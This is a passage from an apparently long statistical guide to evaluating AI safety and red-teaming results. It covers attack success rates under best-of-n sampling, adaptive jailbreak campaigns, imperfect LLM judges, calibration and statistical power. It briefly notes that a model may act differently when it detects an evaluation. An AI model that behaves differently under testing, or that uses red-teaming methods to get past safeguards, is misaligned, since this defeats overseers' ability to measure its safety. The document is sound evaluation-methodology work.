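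Li measured how much selection lowers the scores of the models used for it. The coding benchmark in the study keeps tasks solved by fewer than half of a panel of models. With eight models on the panel, a member scored 4.07 points lower than it would have if an outside model had taken its place. With 96, the penalty fell to 0.39 points. Model A in the worked example is a panel of one, so the whole penalty falls on it.

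About a third of the penalty remained when the panel members answered the same tasks in a different prompt format, even though those answers were not used in the selection. When four of the eight members came from one model family, other models in that family were also penalized, scoring 0.66 points lower relative to comparable models than they did with a more varied panel. An earlier study, *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (2021), also warned that filtered test sets can be unfairly hard for models built on the same base as the filtering model. A developer who tests a new model on prompts that elicited harmful outputs from its predecessor may therefore make the new model look worse than a competitor's but much better than the predecessor.

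### When can attack success rates be compared?

Testers can also select outputs by trying a prompt many times and counting the best attempt. This violates the condition that Chouldechova and colleagues call conceptual coherence, which requires the underlying probabilities to be comparable. Their second condition, measurement validity, requires the observed rates to be valid measurements of those probabilities.

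Their main example is a published comparison of two attack methods on Llama 2 13B, with success rates of 0.89 and 0.31. The first method collected 392 outputs per request and used the most promising one, while the second used a single output. If each attempt has a 1% chance of working, the chance of at least one success in 392 is

$$1-0.99^{392}=0.98.$$

The comparison therefore can't show which method is better. In their own experiment, Chouldechova and colleagues sampled 50 outputs from the smaller Llama 2 7B for each of a set of harmful requests with no jailbreak. At least one output succeeded for 83% of requests. The best of 17 jailbreaks in an earlier study had scored 88% on the same model, although with a different judge.

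Measurements can be invalid even when the number of attempts is the same. Chouldechova and colleagues examined ten supposedly harmful prompts about political activities and found that complying with only one would clearly break the policy they were meant to test. Seven were borderline and two were harmless. Even a precise interval for the success rate on those prompts would be weak evidence about harmful political uses. Errors by the judge also threaten validity.

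They also distinguish attacks scored on the prompts used to develop them from attacks scored on new prompts. Suppose a tester tries 20 templates on the same 40 requests, and every template has a true success rate of 10%. If the results are independent, the best template will typically succeed about eight times, for an observed rate of 20%. Testing that template again on new requests would remove this upward bias.

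### Adaptive campaigns

In adaptive red-teaming, the attacker chooses each probe based on the model's earlier answers. Early probes may have almost no chance of working while later ones have a high chance, so there is no single harm rate for the binomial formula to estimate. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) notes that open-ended red-teaming changes the test distribution as it finds new attacks.

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, argues that the independent unit is the whole campaign. An expert who sends a hundred probes, each informed by the last, has run one trial. A second trial requires starting again with a different operator or random seed and no shared information.

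Suppose the 40 prompts for each model in the running example came from one adaptive campaign, which broke model A and failed against model B. If we count campaigns instead of prompts, the result is 1 success in 1 attempt against model A and 0 in 1 against model B. With uniform priors, the probability that model B is worse is then about 17%, compared with 2.75% when we counted prompts. A few independent campaigns can still be strong evidence if their results are consistent. If three campaigns all break model A and three others all fail against model B, the probability falls to 1.4%.

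A failed campaign is only informative if it would probably have succeeded against an unsafe model and failed against a safe one. In Kaur's illustration, a campaign succeeds 90% of the time against an unsafe model and 10% of the time against a safe one, so one failure favours the safe hypothesis by 9 to 1. If the campaign instead succeeded against a safe model 85% of the time, the ratio would be only 1.5 to 1. By comparison, finding no harmful outputs on 520 fixed prompts favours a harm rate of 0.05% over 0.1% by only 1.3 to 1.

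To estimate the 90% figure, the evaluator needs a positive control, a model known to be capable of the harmful behaviour. Kaur says laboratories often build such models but almost never report how often their procedures succeed against them. The figure may be too high for the model under test if that model behaves differently when it detects an evaluation.

The success rate of a campaign depends on its budget. In its adaptive test of Astra, OpenAI counts the model as passing only if it gives no unsafe help in any of $n$ attempts, and reports the result for different values of $n$. A fair comparison runs separate campaigns against each model with the same budget. Testing model B on the conversations that broke model A would bring back the selection problem.

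### Stopping at the fourth failure

A tester may also decide when to stop by looking at the results. Suppose they planned to keep testing model A until its fourth harmful output, which came on prompt 40. The last output must be harmful, so the other three can fall anywhere among the first 39. The likelihoods for the two designs are

$$\binom{40}{4}p^4(1-p)^{36}\quad\text{and}\quad\binom{39}{3}p^4(1-p)^{36}.$$

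The two likelihoods differ only by a constant factor, which cancels when we compute the posterior. With a uniform prior, the posterior is Beta(5,37) either way. *The Bayesian Way* (2025) uses a similar example, with 3 successes in 12 trials, to illustrate the likelihood principle, which holds that inference should depend only on the likelihood of the observed data.

Frequentist methods also consider results that could have occurred but didn't, and these depend on the design. Suppose we test whether model A's harm rate could be as high as 20%. If we fix 40 prompts in advance, the p-value is the probability of four or fewer harmful outputs, 0.076. If we instead stop at the fourth harmful output, it is the probability of needing at least 40 prompts, 0.033. Only the second is below the usual 5% threshold. The unbiased estimate of the rate changes too, from 4/40 (10%) to 3/39 (7.7%).

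The credible interval is the same under both designs, but its coverage differs. At a true rate of 10%, the equal-tailed interval with a uniform prior contains the true rate 94% of the time when the number of prompts is fixed at 40, and 92% of the time when sampling stops at the fourth failure. At very low rates, coverage under the stopping rule approaches 91%. Most of the misses occur when the four failures come early, which makes the model look worse than it is.

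Both views are correct, but about different questions. The earlier proof that a credible interval's coverage averages 95% over the prior also holds when the stopping time is part of the data, so a Bayesian who believes the prior can ignore the stopping rule. An evaluator who wants 95% coverage at particular harm rates still has to account for it. Even some default Bayesian priors depend on the stopping rule. Jeffreys' rule gives one prior for a fixed sample size and another, proportional to $p^{-1}(1-p)^{-1/2}$, for stopping at a set number of failures.

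Stopping as soon as the result looks decisive is more dangerous. Schultzberg and Frånberg (2026) show in *Bayesian Inference Procedures for A/B Testing* that, with a flat prior, stopping once the posterior probability of a difference crosses a threshold is the same as checking a p-value repeatedly and stopping once it is low enough. The posterior is still a valid update of the prior, but the false-alarm rate is no longer controlled. With normally distributed data, five equally spaced checks at the 5% level raise it to about 14%.

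They recommend stopping on a Bayes factor if false alarms matter. For any proper prior, the probability that the Bayes factor against a true point hypothesis ever reaches 20 is at most 5%, however often the evaluator checks. For a single model, the harm rates against which the Bayes factor is below 20 form an interval. Updating this interval as outputs come in gives a confidence sequence, which means that, with at least 95% probability, every interval in the series contains the true rate. With a uniform prior and no harmful outputs in 40, the interval for model B is 0 to 15.4%, compared with a one-sided bound of 7.0% for a fixed sample. For model A it is about 1% to 31%. An evaluator who can fix the sample size in advance gets a much narrower interval.

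The Bayesian argument for ignoring the stopping rule also requires the rule to be "non-informative", a term from Raiffa and Schlaifer that *Robust Bayesianism and Likelihoodism* (2020) discusses. Roughly, once we know the recorded results, we must learn nothing more about the harm rate from the decision to stop. A tester who stops because of failures they didn't record breaks this condition. So does a developer who repeats a 40-prompt test until one sample is clean and publishes only that sample. If a model has a 5% harm rate, 13% of 40-prompt samples are clean, and ten attempts will produce at least one clean sample about 75% of the time.

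### Prompts generated by Metropolis-Hastings

Some researchers use Metropolis-Hastings to find prompts that cause failures rather than to sample harm rates. In *SecureForge*, Einstein, Liu and colleagues (2026) use it to study ordinary coding requests that lead models to write insecure code. They first generate candidate requests and keep those for which an automatic code checker found a weakness in the model's output. Each kept request starts a chain. A language model proposes a reworded task, and the algorithm accepts or rejects it so that requests should appear in proportion to their probability of causing a failure.

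The resulting prompts are a poor sample for estimating a rate, even if the chain works perfectly. Let $\theta$ be a prompt's probability of failure, with mean $p$ and variance $\rho\,p(1-p)$ across the population. Sampling prompts in proportion to $\theta$ gives an average failure probability of

$$\frac{E[\theta^2]}{E[\theta]}=p+\rho(1-p).$$

This is the same formula as for rerunning a model on prompts that had already drawn a harmful output from it once. With $p=10\%$ and $\rho=0.75$, the average is again 77.5%. Successive prompts are also related, because each rewords the one before.

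Weighting each prompt by $1/\theta$ would in principle undo the tilt, provided every prompt had some chance of failing. But Einstein and colleagues estimate each $\theta$ from a limited number of outputs, assume that rewording one prompt into another is as likely as the reverse, and run each chain for only 35 steps from a request already known to fail. These shortcuts matter less for their purpose of collecting varied failures to improve the instructions given to coding models. The improved instructions cut vulnerabilities by up to 48%.

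Their headline figure, that frontier models produced vulnerable code 23% of the time, comes from 250 requests held out from the Metropolis-Hastings step. Those requests had still passed the first screening for failure, so the figure describes selected prompts. In a separate analysis of 203 real coding tasks, 22 (11%) introduced at least one vulnerability. That analysis counted weaknesses added to existing projects during sessions with coding agents, so the gap between 23% and 11% doesn't measure the effect of selection alone.

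## What does an imperfect judge do to the interval?

The binomial formula assumes that every label is correct, but evaluators usually label outputs with an automated judge, such as a keyword rule or another language model. The judge's mistakes change the rates that the interval describes, and running more prompts doesn't correct this.

### From true rates to judged rates

A judge's sensitivity (Se) is the probability that it marks a harmful output as harmful. Its specificity (Sp) is the probability that it marks a harmless output as harmless. If a model's harm rate is $p$, the judge flags a share

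$$q=p\,\mathrm{Se}+(1-p)(1-\mathrm{Sp})$$

of its outputs. The first term is the harmful outputs that the judge catches, and the second is its false alarms. With a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.95, two models with harm rates of 10% and 1% look like this:

| | Model A | Model B | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True harm rate | 10% | 1% | 9 points | 10 |
| Share flagged by the judge | 12.5% | 5.75% | 6.75 points | 2.2 |

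The judge's errors distort the ratio most because false alarms make up 86% of model B's flagged outputs. Even if model B never produced a harmful output, the judge would flag 5% of its outputs, and the measured ratio would be only 2.5.

False alarms cancel in the difference when the judge makes the same errors on both models:

$$q_A-q_B=(\mathrm{Se}+\mathrm{Sp}-1)(p_A-p_B).$$

The factor $\mathrm{Se}+\mathrm{Sp}-1$, known as Youden's J, is 0.75 here. As long as J is positive, the difference keeps its sign but shrinks, which makes it harder to detect. Two equally safe models still have equal rates, so the judge doesn't create a false difference.

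The same formula applies when a developer tests one model against a safety limit. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) converts the limit on the true failure rate into a limit on the judged rate. With this judge, a 5% limit becomes 8.75%.

### Errors that depend on the model

A judge may make more mistakes on one model's outputs because of how that model writes. Suppose models A and B both have a harm rate of 2%, but model A repeats the harmful request before refusing it, and the judge sometimes mistakes this for compliance. The judge's specificity is 95% on model A and 99% on model B, and its sensitivity is 80% on both. The judge then flags 6.5% of model A's outputs and 2.6% of model B's, so model A looks 2.5 times as harmful.

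With 40 prompts each, sampling error would usually hide this false difference. With 2,000 prompts each, a typical 95% interval is 2.6 to 5.2 percentage points, which is narrow but excludes the true difference. At low harm rates, almost the whole gap in specificity appears as a difference in the judged rates, because nearly all outputs are harmless. A gap in sensitivity matters much less because it affects only the few harmful outputs.

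Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a reversal of this kind in judgements of correctness. On biology questions, Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B. When Mistral Large judged the answers, Gemma appeared 12.7 points less accurate (interval 7.9 to 17.3). The judge's J was 0.38 for Qwen's answers and 0.09 for Gemma's. Correcting both models with one shared estimate of the judge's errors widened Gemma's apparent deficit to 33 points, because the correction divides the gap by J.

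High agreement with human raters doesn't rule this out. Arawjo simulated equally good conditions and ran standard tests on the uncorrected judge scores. With pass/fail labels, a judge with a Cohen's kappa of 0.81 still led to false positives about 37% of the time. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, and many researchers would call 0.81 "almost perfect". For ratings on a five-point scale, the risk was highest when agreement was between 0.80 and 0.90. A likely reason is that a judge with little random error has high agreement, and the lower noise makes its remaining bias easier for a test to detect.

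He also shows the problem with real data, using essays by English learners on four topics. Trained raters' scores didn't differ significantly between topics (p = 0.47). Six language models, whose scores he averaged, had "substantial" agreement with the raters, but their scores differed significantly in three of the six comparisons between topics.

### Swapping the judge

In *When Scanners Lie*, Erez, Hofman and colleagues (2026) tested how much red-team results depend on the judge. They ran the vulnerability scanner Garak on three models, then had Grok-4.1 label the same outputs. Garak's own evaluators, most of which are simple rules, disagreed with Grok-4.1 on more than 5% of outputs in 22 of 25 attack categories. They disagreed on more than half in six categories, including one where they disagreed on 97%.

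The share of outputs on which two judges disagree is an upper limit on how much the attack success rate changes between them, because disagreements in opposite directions cancel. The headline figure that reported rates can vary by up to ±33 percentage points is also an upper limit. Erez and colleagues calculated each range from the share of outputs on which Grok-4.1 disagreed with a third judge, GPT-5.2, and a rate would move that far only if all the disagreements went the same way.

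In the 22 unstable categories, Grok-4.1 agreed with GPT-5.2 89% of the time and Garak's evaluators did so 72% of the time, although Garak's did better in four categories. GPT-5.2 itself agreed with a human annotator on 93% of 200 outputs, with 10 false positives and 4 false negatives. At most 196 of those outputs were failed attacks, so its false-positive rate in this sample was at least 5%. For a model with a true rate of 1%, a false-positive rate that high would produce more false positives than real successes.

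Erez and colleagues found similar uncertainty ranges for all three models and suggest reusing them in future scans with the same judge. Reusing them is risky when comparing two models, because a judge could be 90% accurate on both but raise false alarms on one and miss harmful outputs from the other. Accuracy is also a poor guide at low harm rates. If 2% of outputs are harmful, a judge that marks everything harmless is 98% accurate.

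### Adding the judge to the posterior

The simplest correction solves the formula for the true rate:

$$\hat p=\frac{\hat q+\mathrm{Sp}-1}{\mathrm{Se}+\mathrm{Sp}-1}.$$

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends this estimate, which comes from disease screening, and gives an interval that also allows for uncertainty about the judge. At low harm rates, the estimate can be negative. If the judge had a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.95, and flagged 4 of 40 outputs from model A and 0 of 40 from model B, the corrected rates would be 6.7% and −6.7%. *Bayesian analysis of tests with unknown specificity and sensitivity* (Gelman and Carpenter, 2020) points out the same problem for rare diseases. A Bayesian model avoids it by giving negative rates zero prior probability.

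To learn the judge's error rates, the evaluator needs a calibration set, a separate collection of outputs with both human and judge labels. Suppose it has $m_1$ harmful outputs, of which the judge labels $a$ correctly, and $m_0$ harmless ones, of which it labels $b$ correctly. If the judge makes the same errors on both models, the full likelihood is proportional to

$$\prod_{M=A,B} q_M^{\,y_M}(1-q_M)^{n_M-y_M}\;\times\;\mathrm{Se}^{a}(1-\mathrm{Se})^{m_1-a}\;\times\;\mathrm{Sp}^{b}(1-\mathrm{Sp})^{m_0-b}.$$

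Here $y_M$ counts the outputs the judge flagged, and $q_M$ depends on $p_M$, Se and Sp through the earlier formula. Multiplying by priors for the four unknowns gives the posterior. The harm rates no longer have independent Beta posteriors, because each now also depends on the judge's errors. The Metropolis-Hastings chain works as in the running example, except that it proposes new values for all four unknowns and computes the two values of $q$ before accepting or rejecting the proposal.

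There are alternatives to a Markov chain. Baxter (2020), in *Bayesian Beta-Binomial Prevalence Estimation Using an Imperfect Test*, knew of no closed form for the posterior of a single rate. He drew independent values of the test's two error rates from their Beta distributions and averaged over them at each point on a grid of possible rates. A chain is easier than a grid to extend to two models, each with its own error rates. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) estimates one model's failure rate without a posterior, using constrained maximum likelihood on a few human labels and many judge labels.

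Suppose the judge caught 8 of 10 harmful outputs in the calibration set and correctly passed 38 of 40 harmless ones. With uniform priors, approximate calculations for the running example give these results:

| What the evaluator assumes about the judge | Probability that model B is worse |
|---|---|
| No errors | 3% |
| Se 0.80 and Sp 0.95, known exactly | 14% |
| Estimated from one set of 50 labels, same errors on both models | 11% |
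| Estimated from 50 labels per model, separate errors | 18% |

In the second row, the 95% interval for the difference is about −5 to 22 percentage points, compared with −0.2 to 21.3 for a perfect judge. The lower end drops because the imperfect judge would wrongly flag four or more of 40 outputs from a completely safe model 14% of the time.

The probability is slightly lower when the evaluator has to estimate the errors, because model B's clean result is evidence about the judge. With a specificity of 95%, even a completely safe model would get no flags on 40 prompts only 13% of the time. The clean result therefore suggests that the false-alarm rate is below 5%, which makes model A's four flags more likely to be real. This reasoning requires the judge to make the same errors on both models. In the last row it doesn't apply to model A, and the probability rises to 18%.

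### When calibration labels are scarce

The test data alone can't separate a low harm rate from judge errors. A judged rate of 5% could come from a harmless model and a judge with 95% specificity, or from a model with a 5% harm rate and a perfect judge. The information to distinguish these cases has to come from the calibration set and the priors.

Sensitivity is especially hard to estimate because it requires harmful outputs. In a random sample of 50 outputs from a model with a 1% harm rate, an evaluator expects to find half of one. Suppose the judge never raises false alarms and flags none of model B's 40 outputs. The upper bound on model B's harm rate then depends mainly on what the evaluator assumes about sensitivity:

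| Information about sensitivity | One-sided 95% upper bound |
|---|---|
| Known to be 100% | 7.0% |
| 8 of 10 harmful outputs caught, uniform prior | 10% |
| No harmful outputs to check, uniform prior from 50% to 100% | 10% |
| No harmful outputs to check, uniform prior from 0% to 100% | 81% |

The last two rows use identical data. A prior that allows the judge's sensitivity to be near zero also allows model B to produce harmful output most of the time without the judge detecting it.

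Some analysts set the priors directly from calibration counts. *When Bayes goes bad* (2026), a paper on estimating disease rates, uses Beta distributions whose parameters are the numbers of right and wrong results. If the judge made no false alarms in the calibration set, the second parameter for specificity is zero, but a Beta distribution needs both parameters to be positive. Starting from a uniform prior avoids this by adding one to each count.

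A well-known example of this dependence on priors is a 2020 survey of coronavirus antibodies in Santa Clara County, California, where 50 of 3,330 people tested positive. In earlier checks, the test had wrongly flagged 2 of 401 known negatives and detected 103 of 122 known positives. The survey's first estimate was that 2.5% to 4.2% of residents had been infected. Gelman and Carpenter, who allowed for uncertainty about the test but did not adjust for the unrepresentative sample, obtained an interval of 0% to 1.8%.

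They then let the test's accuracy vary between studies. Only three studies had measured sensitivity, and with weak priors on the variation, the interval widened to 0–16%, even though only 1.5% of people had tested positive. With a stronger prior, it narrowed to 0.1–2.1%. An evaluator using a judge calibrated on a few older models similarly has to decide how different the judge's errors might be on a new one.

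The prior on the false-positive rate also affects the interval. In the same survey, Baxter found a posterior with a second peak at zero because the false-positive rate was close to the rate he was estimating. Replacing the uniform prior on false positives with Beta(1,99), which has a mean of 1%, raised the lower end of the interval from 0.09% to 0.27% and nearly removed the second peak.

Gelman and Vehtari (2022), in *Sensitivity and specificity in coronavirus testing*, provide Stan code for these models and show that nearly all the information about the test's accuracy came from the calibration counts rather than the survey. In one of the models with varying accuracy, the chains sometimes got stuck on a minor peak, so the notebook uses another algorithm to find better starting points.

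More calibration labels help, but estimating a single low rate precisely takes many of them. Using the variance formula from Lee and colleagues, we calculate that if the judge's specificity is 95%, an evaluator would need about 3,200 labelled harmless outputs to estimate a 1% harm rate to within one percentage point, even with unlimited test prompts. Estimating the difference between two models takes far fewer labels if the judge's errors are the same for both, because most of the uncertainty about specificity cancels. Checking that assumption requires labelled outputs from each model.

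Human errors also affect the calibration. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) notes that an evaluator who treats human labels as the truth measures the judge's agreement with people instead of its accuracy. Suppose 2% of outputs are harmful and human raters catch all of them, but also mislabel 2% of the harmless ones. About half of the outputs they call harmful are then harmless, and a perfect judge would appear to have a sensitivity of about 50%. The evaluator can correct for this if the human error rates are known and if human and judge errors are independent among outputs with the same true label. The errors may not be independent, because people and the judge may both mislabel the ambiguous outputs.

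### The AI Security Institute's framework

Dubois, Coppock and colleagues (2025), in *Skewed Score*, propose a Bayesian regression that assesses the judge and compares the models at the same time. For harmful or harmless labels, a version of it would be

$$\log\frac{P(\text{marked harmful})}{P(\text{marked harmless})}=\beta_0+\beta_{\text{grader}}+\beta_{\text{model}}+\beta_{\text{grader, model}}.$$

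The grader term shows whether the judge is stricter than a human, and the model term shows which model gets more harmful labels. The last term shows whether the judge treats one model differently, for instance by favouring outputs from its own model family. Evaluators can add a term for answer length to check for a preference for long answers. They can also let graders of the same type share a prior.

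The UK AI Security Institute's *LLM judges on trial*, a blog post about the framework, says the Bayesian approach suits evaluations with limited or noisy data because it returns a distribution instead of a single estimate. The worked examples in *Skewed Score* use simulated scores, so they show how to interpret the results but don't test the method on real judges.

At low harm rates, the regression can also make ordinary false alarms look like favouritism. In the first example above, the judge has the same sensitivity and specificity on both models. But its errors raise model A's measured harm rate from 10% to 12.5%, an increase of 0.25 in log-odds, and model B's from 1% to 5.75%, an increase of 1.8. With enough data, the last term in the regression would make the judge look biased against model B. An evaluator who wants to separate favouritism from ordinary false alarms needs to estimate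 the judge's specificity on each model.

### Prediction-powered inference

The main non-Bayesian correction doesn't model the judge's errors at all. Prediction-powered inference has people label a random sample of the outputs and uses the average gap between human and judge labels to correct the judge's rate on the rest. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation* (2026) gives the estimate as

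$$\hat p=\frac{\lambda}{U}\sum_{\text{unlabelled}}g_j+\frac{1}{L}\sum_{\text{labelled}}(z_j-\lambda g_j),$$

where $z_j$ is the human label, $g_j$ is the judge's label, and $L$ and $U$ are the numbers of outputs with and without human labels. The weight $\lambda$ controls how much the estimate relies on the judge. Suppose $\lambda$ is 1 and the judge flags 12.5% of the unlabelled outputs. In a random sample of 100 others, it flags 13 while people mark 10 as harmful. The correction is −3 points, and the estimate is 9.5%.

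For any fixed weight, the estimate is unbiased even if the judge is biased, provided the labelled outputs are a random sample and the human labels are correct. An improved version called PPI++ chooses the weight from the data and gives a poor judge little influence. In Fiedler's biology comparison, with separate labels for each model, PPI++ correctly favoured Gemma. But three of its four intervals excluded the true difference of 4.8 points, and one of these ran from 5.9 to 23.7.

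A poor judge can make the original method worse than using human labels alone. In a deforestation experiment with a weak prediction model, *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023) found that the method needed 40 labels to reach a significant result, while the classical method needed 35. *Regression for the Mean* (2024) examines the method's shortcomings with few labels and influenced Arawjo's choice of minimums. His software requires 15 human labels per model and at least 50 outputs with judge scores, and he recommends 30 human labels.

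The benefit depends on the squared correlation $\rho^2$ between human and judge labels. Arawjo gives the number of human labels that a corrected estimate is worth as

$$\frac{L}{1-\rho^2\,(1-L/N)},$$

where $N$ is the total number of outputs. He advises aiming for $\rho^2$ of at least 0.4 and not using the judge below 0.2. However, the correlation also depends on the harm rate. The judge with a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.95 meets the target at one rate and falls below the minimum at the other:

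| True harm rate | $\rho^2$ | Value of 30 human labels among 1,000 outputs |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.46 | 54 labels |
| 1% | 0.10 | 33 labels |

So the judge saves the least human work on well-defended models, whose harmful outputs are hardest to find by hand.

Perfect agreement in the labelled sample causes a problem similar to that of a clean result. If the judge matches all 30 human labels, the method treats it as perfect. At a 1% harm rate, a judge with 80% sensitivity and 99% specificity would match all 30 about 70% of the time. Arawjo suggests adding two invented outputs to each model's labelled set, one false positive and one false negative, and disclosing them.

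The running example has only 40 outputs per model, which is too few for his software. Even without that limit, the recommended 30 human labels per model would total 60, and labelling all 80 outputs by hand would take only 20 more.

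## How large a difference can a few dozen prompts show?

A test with 40 prompts per model has limited power to detect a real difference, even if the judge makes no mistakes, the prompts are independent random draws, and nobody chose them for their results.

When model B gives no harmful output, model A must give at least five before the 95% interval with uniform priors excludes zero, and at least six before Fisher's two-sided exact test finds a difference. If model B stays clean, these are the chances that model A reaches each threshold:

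| Model A's true harm rate | At least 5 in 40 | At least 6 in 40 |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 1% |
| 10% | 37% | 21% |
| 15% | 74% | 57% |
| 20% | 92% | 84% |

With 40 prompts per model, an evaluator is therefore more likely to miss a true difference of ten points than to find it. The table also slightly overstates power, because it assumes that model B never gives a harmful output. If model B's true rate is 1%, it gives at least one harmful output in 40 prompts about a third of the time, and model A then needs seven or more for the difference to be detected. Power falls to 28% when model A's rate is 10%, and to 84% when it is 20%.

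Low power also inflates the differences that are detected. The interval excludes zero only if model A's observed rate is at least 12.5%, so if the true rate is 10%, every such result overstates it. The observed rate among those results averages 15%. If evaluators published only those comparisons, readers would see a gap that is, on average, 50% larger than the real one.

### How many prompts would be enough?

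For two independent samples, the usual approximation for the number of prompts per model that gives 80% power at the two-sided 5% level is

$$n=\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,\big[p_A(1-p_A)+p_B(1-p_B)\big]}{(p_A-p_B)^2}.$$

The 1.96 sets the false-alarm rate and the 0.84 sets the power. The formula gives these approximate sizes:

| True harm rates | Prompts per model | Harmful outputs expected, both models together |
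|---|---|---|
| 20% and 1% | 40 | 8 |
| 10% and 1% | 100 | 11 |
| 5% and 1% | 280 | 17 |
| 2% and 1% | 2,300 | 70 |
| 1% and 0.5% | 4,670 | 70 |
| 0.1% and 0.05% | 47,000 | 70 |

When both rates are low, the number of harmful outputs needed to tell two models apart depends almost entirely on the ratio of their rates. Detecting a twofold difference in rates takes about 70 harmful outputs, and collecting that many takes more prompts when harmful outputs are rarer.

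Kaur, who works at the research lab of the security company APIsec, considers a fall from 1% to 0.5%, because halving the rate is a common claim in safety reports. Detecting this fall with 80% power takes about 3,679 prompts per model with a one-sided test, which looks only for an improvement. Replacing 1.96 with 1.645 in the formula gives this figure.

Public benchmarks are much smaller. In Kaur's simulations of the same one-sided test, AdvBench, an adversarial benchmark with 520 prompts, had 22.6% power, and HarmBench, with 400, had 18.7%. The formula gives 24% and 20%, close enough to confirm the result. None of the eight suites Kaur examined reached 80% power, but for a category of harm with a starting rate of 8%, half of them had enough prompts to detect a halving of the rate. The harm rates in these calculations are assumptions, because developers publish few estimates for current models.

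With 40 prompts per model and true harmful-output rates of 1% and 0.5%, the uniform-prior interval for the difference would exclude zero in fewer than 1 in 10,000 evaluations, so an evaluator could predict the result before running any prompts.

### Bounding one model's rate

Showing that a single model's rate is below some limit takes fewer prompts than comparing two models. If the harm rate is $p$, the probability of a clean result on $n$ independent prompts is $(1-p)^n$. The highest rate that would still give a clean result 5% of the time satisfies

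$$(1-p)^n=0.05,\qquad\text{so}\qquad p=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{-\ln 0.05}{n}\approx\frac{3}{n}.$$

If none of $n$ prompts produces a harmful output, the rule of three gives a one-sided 95% upper bound of about $3/n$ on the harm rate. For 40 prompts, the rule gives 7.5% and the exact formula gives 7.2%, close to the uniform-prior bound of 7.0%.

Eypasch (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, presented the rule to surgeons who reported series of keyhole operations without a death or serious injury. In the published series he selected, no patient had lost a limb or died from an injury to a major blood vessel, but the upper bounds on the risk ranged from 0.4% to 12%. He therefore called it premature, or even irresponsible, to recommend a technique as the method of choice based on one such series. Model B produced no harmful outputs, but that result is similarly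 compatible with a harmful output on one prompt in 14.

An evaluator needs 299 prompts with no harmful outputs to bring the bound below 1%, and seven of the eight suites in Kaur's analysis are that large. A benchmark that can bound one model's rate at 1% can therefore be far too small to show that another model's rate is half that. Ruling out a 1% rate takes only enough prompts for a model with that rate to give an expected three harmful outputs. Comparing the two models on 3,679 prompts each means distinguishing an expected 37 harmful outputs from an expected 18, and both counts vary by chance.

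Testing 299 prompts controls only the risk of passing an unsafe model. A model with a true rate of 0.5% would produce no harmful outputs on 299 prompts just 22% of the time, so most such models would fail despite being below the 1% limit. To have an 80% chance of showing that such a model is below 1%, an evaluator needs nearly 2,000 prompts and has to allow up to 12 harmful outputs. That is still about a quarter of the total number of prompts needed for the two-model comparison.

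How much a clean result should change an evaluator's mind also depends on the rates being compared. Forty harmless outputs favour a rate of 5% over 10% by 8.7 to 1, but they favour 0.5% over 1% by only 1.2 to 1. If all 520 AdvBench prompts produced harmless outputs, the second ratio would be 14 to 1. Kaur links the required ratio to how bad each kind of mistake would be. A regulator who starts with even odds and thinks releasing an unsafe model is 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay needs a ratio of 100 to 1. Distinguishing 0.5% from 1% that strongly takes 915 clean prompts.

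A single harmful output can be reassuring. If a model's harmful-output rate is either 10% or 5%, one harmful output in 40 favours 5% by about 4 to 1, because a model with a 10% rate would usually produce more.

### Detectable differences on shared prompts

When both models get the same prompts, power depends on how often they disagree. The exact McNemar test checks whether the disagreements are split more unevenly than would be expected from fair coin tosses. If there are five disagreements and all go the same way, the two-sided p-value is $2\times(1/2)^5=0.0625$, so no result with five or fewer disagreements can be significant at the 5% level. The running example has four disagreements, so it could not have reached significance on this test however they were split.

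*Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* gives a convenient approximation for the minimum detectable effect, the true difference that a paired test would find 80% of the time. With $n$ prompts, of which a share $d$ produce disagreements, it is

$$2.8\sqrt{\frac{d}{n}}.$$

If two models disagree on 10% of 40 prompts, the minimum detectable effect is 14 points. A difference that large is impossible, because their harm rates can't differ by more than the share of prompts on which they disagree. The detectable effect drops below that share only when there are about eight disagreements, nearly all in the same direction. *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026) also warns against treating a minimum detectable effect as a significance threshold. In the unpaired example with model B clean, an observed gap of 12.5 points is enough to exclude zero, but the true gap has to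 be about 16 points for that to happen 80% of the time.

Small samples work when effects are very large. In *SudoBench*, Siu, Shi and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI agents carry out authorized requests and refuse otherwise identical unauthorized ones. Each comparison used 45 pairs of scenarios, and an agent passed a pair only if it handled both scenarios correctly. The smallest detectable difference ranged from 12.4 to 42.4 points, depending on the number of disagreements. Telling agents who had written a document and what the user was allowed to do often raised their pass rates by 30 to 60 points, so many of the tests were still significant.

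Published power calculations need checking too. *Capable but Careless* (2026), a study of agents that leak private information, gives detectable differences of 11.7 percentage points for 117 scenarios, 17.2 for 50 and 23.4 for 24. It describes the calculation as a comparison of two samples, but the figures match the formula for comparing one sample with a known rate. With two independent samples of each size and the same starting rate of about 65%, the detectable differences are about 16, 23 and 30 points.

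Moderate differences are hard to detect even with a few hundred trials. *Mind the GAP* (2026) examines whether models that give safe text answers also use tools safely. It has about 252 trials per model and condition, and the smallest difference it can reliably detect is 10 to 13 percentage points. Those trials include three runs of each configuration, which the statistical test treats as independent.

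### What an interval that includes zero means

An interval can have the right coverage and still be too wide to answer the evaluator's question. In the running example, the interval of −0.2 to 21.3 points is compatible with both equal harm rates and a gap of 20 points. Reporting that the test found no difference would be wrong if readers will take that to mean the models are equally safe.

Siu and colleagues come close to this mistake when they argue that, given enough disagreements, a small observed difference reflects a small or absent effect rather than a lack of sensitivity. In one comparison, labelling the source of each document raised the pass rate of the model MiMo v2.5 Pro by 2.2 points, with 15 disagreements split eight to seven. Their 95% interval runs from −13.3 to 20.0 points, which is consistent with either a large improvement or a large decline.

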